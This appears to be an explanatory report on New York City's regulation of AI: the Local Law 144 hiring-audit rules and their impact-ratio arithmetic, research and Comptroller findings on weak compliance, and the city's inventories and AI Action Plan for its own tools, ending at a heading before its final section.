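# New York City's AI Policy: The Hiring-Audit Law, the AI Action Plan, the MyCity Chatbot and Local Advocacy

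## What the hiring law requires and how a bias audit is calculated

New York City regulates the software that private employers use to pick staff, and since 2017 it has also tried to oversee the algorithms its own agencies run. The City Council passes local laws, and agencies under the mayor write the detailed rules and enforce them. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does this for hiring software. The State Comptroller, New York State's elected auditor, can check the agencies' work and did so for the hiring law in 2025.

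The hiring law, Local Law 144 of 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year, the employer has posted a summary of the results, and candidates have received notice. The law calls these tools automated employment decision tools, or AEDTs. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, calls it the first law to create a third-party audit regime for AI systems.

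### From the 2020 bill to the 2023 rule

Laurie Cumbo, then the Council's majority leader, sponsored the bill in 2020 as Int. 1894. She told a hearing that November that legislators had to "intervene and prevent unjust hiring", CBS News reported. Civil-rights groups shared the aim but disliked the bill. Twelve of them warned in a joint letter, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), that a company could comply by running a pro forma audit of itself. They asked for outside auditors, a wider definition of the tools, liability for selling or using a biased one, and a right for applicants to sue. Without that right, they feared, even a good law would be "little more than a dead letter". In testimony, the New York Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill as drafted, saying it would "give cover to vendors to continue to sell discriminatory systems" (NYCLU, 2020).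 In *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), a letter on the Center for Democracy & Technology's website, twenty groups pressed the Council to protect disabled applicants. Another coalition, which included labor organizations, wanted a complete moratorium on the tools instead of audits, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*.

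The enacted text, the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), gave the groups some of this. It requires an independent auditor and preserves any right applicants already had to sue under other laws. It creates no new right to sue, sets no penalty for using a tool that turns out to be biased, and does not require the audit to cover disability. The Council passed it on November 10, 2021. The mayor returned it unsigned on December 13, and it became law, to take effect on January 1, 2023.

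DCWP took three attempts to turn the four-page statute into rules an auditor could follow. It published a first draft in September 2022 (*Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, 2022), a second that December (*Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule*), and the final rule in April 2023 (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023). DCWP also postponed enforcement twice, first to April 15, 2023, because of the volume of public comments, according to Schmidt and Hendrick's *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool* (2022), and then to July 5, 2023.

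| | September 2022 draft | December 2022 draft | April 2023 final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a tool that works against other evidence counts | It "overrules or modifies" other conclusions | It overrules them | It overrules them |
| Statistic for tools that give scores | Average score | Share of the group above the median | Share of the group above the median |
| Who cannot be the auditor | Anyone who uses or develops the tool | Also anyone with a job at, or a financial stake in, the employer or vendor | Same as December |
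| Which techniques count as machine learning and the like | Only those refined by cross-validation or with training and testing data | Same as September | DCWP dropped that condition |
| Applicants of unknown sex or race | No provision | No provision | The employer must publish their number |

The first row matters most. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion but doesn't define the phrase, so a score that a recruiter reads alongside a résumé might well have counted. DCWP confined the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence. In September the definition still included a score that modified a recruiter's judgment, but by December the score had to overrule that judgment.

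The "substantially assist" language is in the 2021 statute, and the three-part test is in DCWP's first draft. These dates do not fit the claim by Groves and colleagues that much of the law's weakness comes from a "last-minute addition" of that language. Some of their interviewees blamed lobbying by AI vendors and large employers, which may explain why the test survived. In the 46 comments of January 2023, Groves and colleagues found civil-society groups repeatedly asking DCWP to delete the criterion, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. (Some of the researchers were among the civil-society commenters.) Industry commenters asked DCWP to keep it, and DCWP did. DCWP did widen the law late in the process by dropping the condition about cross-validation, which brought in statistical tools that had not been refined in that way.

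Employers also worried about delay. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, and that waiting ten business days after notifying candidates would prolong staff shortages. The statute requires the ten-day wait, but DCWP's guidance lets employers avoid most of the delay. An employer can post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for any job, whenever it advertises the job. Other commenters thought the city was regulating the wrong thing. One pointed out that nobody can audit a recruiter who spends ten seconds on a résumé, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that AI helps employers avoid their own unconscious bias. They have a fair point about the baseline, because a bias audit compares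 how groups fare under the tool but doesn't measure how the same groups would have fared without it.

### Which tools and jobs the law covers

The law covers a tool only if it produces a prediction or classification, such as a score, ranking or tag, and a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. It does not cover a formula whose weights a person set by hand, and Groves and colleagues note that this is true even if the person chose discriminatory weights on purpose. It also excludes spreadsheets, spam filters and transcription software. The employer must be using the tool to assess people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. Scanning a résumé bank for people to invite to apply does not count, according to DCWP's frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

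Whether the law applies also depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's output. Littler's *New York City Adopts Final Regulations on Use of AI in Hiring*, a note by an employment law firm, describes an employer who ranks 100 résumés by software and advances the first 20 on that ranking alone. That employer is probably covered, but one who treats the ranking as an equal part of the decision probably is not. For example, a software score worth 40% of a decision, alongside two human ratings worth 30% each, is covered, but it would not be if all three were worth a third. Software used later in the hiring process can also be covered. In an example from DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), people read the résumés and choose ten applicants to interview, and the employer then runs software to remove those who are not a "good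 fit". The employer needs an audit because the tool overrules a human decision.

The job must also be "in the city". DCWP reads this as a job done at least part time at a New York City office, or a fully remote job associated with such an office. An employment agency in the city is also covered. Only candidates who live in the city must receive notice.

Each employer applies these tests itself. It does not have to register a tool with DCWP or file its reasons for considering a tool exempt, and applicants have no formal way to challenge its conclusion. Two companies can buy the same model from the same vendor and reach opposite conclusions, because the conclusion depends on how their recruiters use the output. DCWP advises employers to keep records of which tools they used and how, but only as a compliance tip. Applicants can complain, but DCWP asks them for the tool's name and type, which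 someone who never received a notice has little way of knowing.

### What a covered employer must do

**The auditor.** The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for ensuring that an audit has been done, though a vendor may commission one and share it with customers. The auditor must never have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, or hold a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors and sets no qualifications. In January 2023, one commenter asked DCWP to regulate auditors too, arguing that auditing was becoming an industry with its own interests.

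An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use on candidates. Several employers may pool their records, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives small employers enough data, but a firm that adds 100 applicants to a pool of 10,000 will barely change the result, even if its own hiring is very lopsided. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. DCWP has set no threshold for significance and no standard for test data, but it forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, by software or otherwise.

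These gaps are partly deliberate, to leave room for practice to develop. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as its case study of AI auditing, finds that the rules let the auditor or a future standards body decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website, or link to one on another site. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number of people of unknown sex or race, the rates and impact ratios, and the date the employer starts using the tool. It must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

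At least ten business days before using an AEDT, an employer must tell candidates that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer must also disclose what data the tool collects, where the data come from, and how long they are kept. The statute requires the notice to allow candidates to request an alternative selection process. Under the DCWP rule, the notice must explain how to make that request, but the employer does not have to provide an alternative.

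**Penalties.** The New York City Council set a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. If every day after the first counted at the higher rate, using an unaudited tool for thirty days would cost between $14,500 and $44,000. Failing to give a notice is also a separate violation. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fine applied per candidate, which would greatly increase the total for a large employer. DCWP handles only missing audits and notices, and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

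### The arithmetic

For a tool that selects people, or sorts them into classes, the auditor works out a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample, and then the share of each group that beats it:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group who have a score

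In both cases the published result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues) gives a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

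Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8, and it would fall to 0.78 if one fewer woman advanced. The rule is only a rule of thumb. As the twelve groups told the Council in 2020, federal agencies also use tests of statistical significance, and courts have refused to adopt any single arithmetic measure of discrimination.

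Local Law 144 does not set 0.8 or any other impact ratio as a pass mark. DCWP says the law does not require any specific action based on an audit's results, but that anti-discrimination law still applies to employers. The agency's final rule includes a sample audit with made-up "culture fit" scores, in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer who published that table would have met its audit duty.

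The same table shows how much one person's score can change the ratio for a small group. It covers 168 people, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%, so they have to be included. The choice of comparison group has also drawn criticism. Each group is compared with whichever group has the highest rate, so the comparison group is picked after seeing the data. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that this undermines the statistical validity of the test, since analysts traditionally choose the groups beforehand.

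### What the median leaves out

DCWP's September 2022 draft compared groups' average scores. Replacing the average was an improvement, because a ratio of averages depends on the scale. In the draft's example, Hispanic women average 47 points and the top groups 86, a ratio of 0.55. Adding 100 points to everyone's score would raise the ratio to 147 ÷ 186 = 0.79 without changing anyone's rank. The median version avoids this problem because it counts how many people in each group score above the median.

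However, the metric counts applicants at only one cutoff. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this amounts to assuming the employer will accept exactly half of all applicants. They work at Holistic AI, which sells these audits and had raised a version of the objection with DCWP in January 2023, before the final rule.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each take a scored test, and 50 in each group score above the overall median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible result. But the employer has only 20 interview slots and gives them to the highest scorers, 16 from the first group and four from the second. The interview rates are 0.16 and 0.04, a ratio of 0.25.

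Ordinary score distributions can produce this pattern. In one theoretical case from Filippi and colleagues, both groups have bell-shaped scores centered on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The average and the median both give a ratio of 1, however large that difference is. With standard deviations of 5 and 15, which are within the range they consider, a cut-off of 60 would pass about 2% of the narrow group and 25% of the wide one, a ratio of roughly 0.09. A low cut-off would reverse the disadvantage. In another case, the lower halves of the two groups match, but one group's upper half clusters around 70 and the other's around 80. The whole disparity therefore lies above the midpoint, where most competitive hiring takes place.

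They also tested real scores, from 0 to 100, that ten models at a recruitment company had given to 77,460 candidates. The company's actual cut-off was 50. They compared results by sex and by ethnicity for each model, which made 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the median and the real cut-off agreed on whether any group fell below 0.8. In three, a group fell below 0.8 with the real cut-off but not with the median. Two of those gaps were substantial, both for candidates of two or more ethnicities (0.85 with the median and 0.75 with the real cut-off under one model, 0.88 and 0.78 under another). The third was small (0.800 and 0.786). In the last comparison, a group fell below 0.8 with the median but not with the real cut-off. So the flaw is real and, on this evidence, moderate, though a cut-off at the middle of the scale is a less demanding test than the invented employer above, which took one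 applicant in ten.

Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover every possible cut-off: the average impact ratio, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. But the two can disagree. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the first of those two models had an average of 0.83, on which the group would also have been cleared, but a share of 0.65, on which it was flagged. Both measures also require a decision about what value counts as a fail and which cut-offs are likely, and Filippi and colleagues recommend computing several metrics. Where the employer's cut-off is known, they say it is better to use that and treat the tool as one that selects candidates.

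DCWP's choice still has several advantages. An auditor can compute the median version without knowing any employer's cut-off, which matters when many employers share a tool and each sets its own. The calculation is also easy to check. A single compulsory formula keeps auditors from choosing whichever one gives the most favorable result, and several of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted a standard metric for protected groups, provided it suited the purpose. DCWP also lets auditors add analysis beyond the required formula, so an auditor who knew about the 20 interview slots could report the 0.25, though the rule doesn't require anyone to ask how many slots there are.

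Even at the right cut-off, a good impact ratio would not show whether a tool can identify applicants who could do the job. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant, for example, would score close to 1.0 in a large sample. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats the disparate-impact calculation as the law's bare minimum and argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

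All of this follows from the legal text and simple arithmetic, and it shows what a lawful audit could miss. How often audits do miss it depends on where employers set their cut-offs, which the rule does not require them to publish.

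## What studies and inspections found about compliance with the hiring law

Employers post their bias audits on their own websites and DCWP keeps no public list, so researchers had to search for them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched in October and November 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the hiring tool. Some of the 18 used the same vendor's software and had posted the same report, so there were only 13 different reports. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

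Most of these employers had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs and was not typical of the city. Wright and colleagues also drew on a pilot search that had already found employers with audits, which probably raised the share.

### Why a missing audit proves little

The students found no audit on the websites of the other 373 employers, which may or may not have been breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use an AEDT, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping its audit private. The students may also have missed the page with the audit, and some employers send their notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders can't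 tell whether an employer is complying, not that it is partly complying.

The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many employers use tools that the law covers. If 20 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used them, the 14 posted audits would mean that 70% complied. If 200 did, the rate would be 7%. The law may not even cover every employer that posted an audit, since one included a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT.

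Consumer Reports, working with the researchers, emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. If that is true, the law changed how the company hires in a way that a count of posted audits would not show.

There is also some evidence that employers hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 reports were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match those counts.) But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups,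 though it may have stopped using the tool.

Withholding an audit can save an employer money. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer could owe at most $547,500 for a year of non-compliance, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination suit that relied on the audit's published figures could cost far more. They say their data are consistent with employers hiding audits for this reason but can't prove it.

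Published audits are of little use to job seekers. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in their searches, and only 31% of the documents they identified as audits were audits. None of the 13 reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until early November 2024 and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, and contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. That comparison is suggestive at best, because much of that software only stores and sorts applications, which Local Law 144 does not cover. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, which is more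 telling because an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This share is much higher than the nine low ratios out of 386 partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit by sex, by race and by both together can contain more than twenty ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

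The biggest gap in the audits is missing data on applicants' sex or race. For this reason, 83% of the audits left some applicants out of the calculation, and several left out far more than they included. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving women an impact ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all of them were women and the tool selected five, the women's selection rate would be 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67.

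Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits. For each group, they assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it, and worked out the lowest and highest selection rates that were then possible:

selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

In the example, the women's rate could be from 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30 to 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio that could be from 0.6 to 1.27. In the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

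That worst case is unlikely because the missing applicants would all have to come from one group. The share that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28% when the researchers instead assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased. DCWP requires auditors to report only the number of applicants of unknown sex or race, but auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by also publishing the selection rate for these applicants, since the tool has already scored them.

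About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real candidates. Some auditors had filled in applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so their results didn't measure how the hiring tool scored people. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Audits that pool data from several employers, which DCWP allows, are harder to judge. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appear to include results from the same analyses. This may be lawful, but a JetBlue applicant cannot tell how much of the audit reflects JetBlue's own hiring. The pooled results for scoring tools also don't show what happened at each employer's cut-off, because the required calculation uses the median score.

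Some reports also broke the rules or contained arithmetic errors. Of the audits, 86% omitted the date when the employer first used the tool, which the employer must disclose. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the highest-scoring one. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

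### Auditors' experience

Auditors often struggle to get data. The employer needs the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only real adversary in the process, and two others had encountered non-disclosure agreements. Some clients had never collected data on race or sex and took this to mean that their tools couldn't be biased.

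When data on applicants' race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from applicants' names, which DCWP forbids. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half female, but that assumption can't show whom the tool favored.

Auditors have even more discretion in choosing which records to analyze. One said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so. A reader of the published summary would have trouble detecting such selection. Some employers had another department do the audit because they considered it independent, although DCWP's final rule excludes anyone employed by the company. Auditors also disagreed about whether they could advise a client on fixing a tool and still count as independent, and two preferred not to call themselves auditors.

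The interviews took place between July and December 2023, when everyone was new to the law, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. The interviews are good evidence that these practices occur, but not of how common they are. Some auditors also saw benefits. One said the law had made clients think about how they use AI and write down what their systems do.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe similar problems from inside Eticas, a company that sells software for complying with the law, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The racial breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. They want audits to use only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. They also want regulators to pick a small share of audited systems and run them alongside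 the auditor, because an auditor otherwise has to trust the client's data.

They also propose abolishing the rule that lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. If applicants mirrored the city's population, an audit could omit Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial men and women from its breakdown by race and sex combined. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of impact ratios under this rule. Abolishing it would add more of the unstable ratios that very small groups produce, but publishing those groups' counts without ratios would avoid that.

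### Fair on average, unequal by job

The largest study of these tools in use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used records from the vendor pymetrics rather than published audits. Pymetrics' software recommends or rejects applicants based on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

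Taken together, the results satisfy the four-fifths rule. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were also above 0.8. But employers hire for one job at a time, and US discrimination guidelines also treat each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position, counting it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

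About 10.6% of the positions that could be tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 5.3% showed it against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group for each of these jobs, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. A press report, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 31%.

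Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham to imagine a model that favors one group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. For example, the software might recommend 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, and the reverse for a finance job. Across both jobs, it would recommend half of each group, for a perfect ratio of 1.0, even though the Black applicants' ratio for the finance job would be 0.67.

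A pooled audit under Local Law 144 can hide this pattern by mixing different kinds of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that DCWP's worked example appears to merge all the data, and they recommend measuring each position separately. This would help, but it would not work for every job. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, and many employers hire far fewer people than the employers in this data.

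The records also show that, among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected by chance if the decisions were independent. An audit that compares groups would not reveal this harm, because every group could have a ratio of 1.0 even if the same individuals were rejected repeatedly.

None of these were Local Law 144 audits. The data predate enforcement and come from one vendor's games, and London was the most common city. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which the researchers think made them undercount the affected positions. Adverse impact also does not prove that an employer broke the law, since a test may serve a legitimate business need. The study does show that averaging across jobs can hide large gaps in a real system, even one whose vendor tried to remove bias from each model.

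### The State Comptroller's audit

Unlike the academics, the State Comptroller's office could question DCWP's staff and check how the agency handled cases. Its audit, published in December 2025, covered the law's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two in that time, according to a technology company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

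The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by making 12 calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline. Only three went to the right place. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that operators sent most of the others to different agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits, including the HireVue ones with matching results. Twelve calls is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that employers are complying.

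In the second test, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already checked. They found at least 17 potential violations, while DCWP had found one problem. The potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

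One company can have several of those 17 potential violations, and nobody has formally established any of them, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%, broke the law. The 32 names came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, and every company on those lists had published something. The sample therefore excluded any employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

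DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Its commissioner had told the City Council much the same in June 2025. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and took an "education-first approach". The lack of resources is a fair explanation for weak enforcement, but DCWP's reply gives little reason to think that employers are complying, because the agency had hardly looked for violations.

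The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to:

- give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff and track each complaint through to enforcement;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits every year;
- review audits more thoroughly, with technical help from the Office of Technology and Innovation;
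- interview companies, ask them to demonstrate their tools and examine system documents.

DCWP would not commit to studying why it gets so few complaints or to setting up a process to find unreported violations. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some of them. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has that power and rarely uses it.

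In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. In January 2026, DLA Piper, a firm that advises employers on compliance, predicted that employers may face more investigations and higher penalties. Neither DLA Piper nor Timko and Schmidt report a fine.

The website searches and the Comptroller's audit both found that few employers have published audits and that many of the published audits have faults. These findings are not fully independent, because the Comptroller's sample grew out of the earlier searches. More website searches would find more audits, but calculating a compliance rate would require asking employers that have posted nothing what software they use and how much weight they give it. Until the Council changes the law, DCWP is best placed to ask them, but it declined to take on this kind of work. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit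 with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer says it uses the score.

### Local Law 25 of 2026

The Council has since ordered its own study of a different workforce, city employees. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which it passed on December 18, 2025 and the mayor returned unsigned on January 20, 2026, requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect these employees' hiring and daily work. The department must include any feedback it receives from them. An earlier version of the bill would have created a task force that included DCWP. The final law leaves DCWP out and requires the technology department to consult the city's personnel agency and the Mayor's Office of Operations.

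The department must send its report to the mayor and the Council's speaker within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it, so no results were due yet as of December 2026. The law also does not require the department to find out which private employers use AEDTs.

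## Reviews and tests of the city's own AI: the task force, the Action Plan and the MyCity chatbot

The city began trying to oversee its own algorithms before it passed the hiring law. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, proposed that agencies publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. His bill would also have let the public run their own data through the software and see the results. City officials objected that published code would help people attack or game the systems, and the Council removed both requirements. The bill it passed that December instead created a temporary Automated Decision Systems Task Force to recommend how the city should manage such tools.

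The task force started work in 2018 under Mayor Bill de Blasio. It didn't meet in public for nearly a year, and its report took 18 months, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). It had no power to make agencies disclose anything. In April 2019 two members, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University and Solon Barocas of Cornell, complained to the Council that the city had not told them which systems it used, and the task force finished without a full list. Its report, in November 2019, recommended a central structure to guide agencies, more public education and formal procedures for managing the systems, but did not assess any particular system. The next month the AI Now Institute, then a research center at New York University, published a shadow report that criticized the process and made its own recommendations.

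De Blasio created a central post, the algorithms management and policy officer, by executive order. In the 25 months the order was in effect, the city set up a way for agencies to report their tools but wrote no policies on fair use and no procedure for complaints, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). Mayor Eric Adams ended the post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). He did not need the Council's consent because the post was based on an executive order.

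### Yearly lists of algorithmic tools

The Council then put the reporting into law. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires each agency to list the algorithmic tools it used in the previous year, and the mayor's office must send the compiled list to the Council's speaker by March 31, according to *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. City officials told a Council hearing in October 2024 that the list covers only tools with a "material public impact", according to a transcript on citymeetings.nyc (2024). They had worked with 45 agencies the year before and had just asked 24 more offices to take part, including the Council.

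The lists have grown. Agencies reported 21 tools in total for 2021. Nine agencies alone reported 40 for 2025, according to NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35* (2026). The Mayor's Office reported none for 2021 and 12 for 2025, while the police department reported three in both years. The growth could reflect more tools or fuller reporting. We can't tell which from the lists, because they depend on what agencies choose to report.

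The early lists appear to have been incomplete. Agencies reported 23 tools for 2020 but the city published only 16, according to a State Comptroller's audit cited by City & State. The city decided it did not need to disclose tools that the Department of Probation had reported. The Department of Education had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to plan lessons for individual students.

That audit, published in February 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and looked closely at four agencies. The auditors concluded that the city "does not have an effective AI governance framework". None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its AI tools. The police department pointed out that a federal standards institute had evaluated its facial recognition software, but the auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation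 or decided how accurate the software needed to be. The Department of Buildings let approved facade inspectors use AI but did not know which tools they used.

The child welfare agency did better. It kept detailed records and took steps against bias in a model that picks which of its investigations get an extra review. Critics still object that the agency's risk model uses facts linked to poverty, such as neighborhood and family size. City Hall responded that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that putting technology under one office had left the city better placed to manage AI.

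### The AI Action Plan

Eight months later, Adams published a plan from the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2023) contains 37 actions for the city's own use of AI. Within three months, OTI was to set up a steering committee of city agencies, agree on principles and definitions, and issue preliminary guidance on generative AI. Within a year, it was to start work on a process for assessing the risks of AI projects, and within two years, to start monitoring tools already in use. OTI also promised contract standards for buying AI, public listening sessions and a yearly progress report.

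None of these commitments was legally binding. Only public reporting was already covered by a law, Local Law 35, and the plan proposed to go beyond that law's requirements. OTI set a completion date for 17 of the 37 actions and only a start date for another 17, and it called the remaining three ongoing. The risk assessment process and the monitoring of tools in use, which come closest to oversight, had only start dates.

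After a year, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) counted 30 of the plan's 37 actions as "initiated or completed". OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) lists 35 after two years, with 27 complete and eight in progress. The risk assessment process and the monitoring were both still in progress. OTI had drafted risk documents and tried them on several agency projects.

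Four of the 17 actions with a completion deadline were still in progress when the last deadline arrived. They were guidance on consulting the public, a definition of OTI's role in agency projects, a directory of AI tools the city had already bought, and the contract standards. OTI changed the goal for the contract standards from completing them within 24 months to starting them within that time.

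Jennifer Gutiérrez, who then chaired the Council's technology committee, called the plan "words on a page". An OTI spokesperson, Ray Legendre, told City & State that the expert panel, the guidance and the listening sessions were "real-world, substantive actions". The city had done those things, but a steering committee and a set of principles do not stop an agency from using a tool that nobody has checked.

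### The 2026 follow-up and the new oversight office

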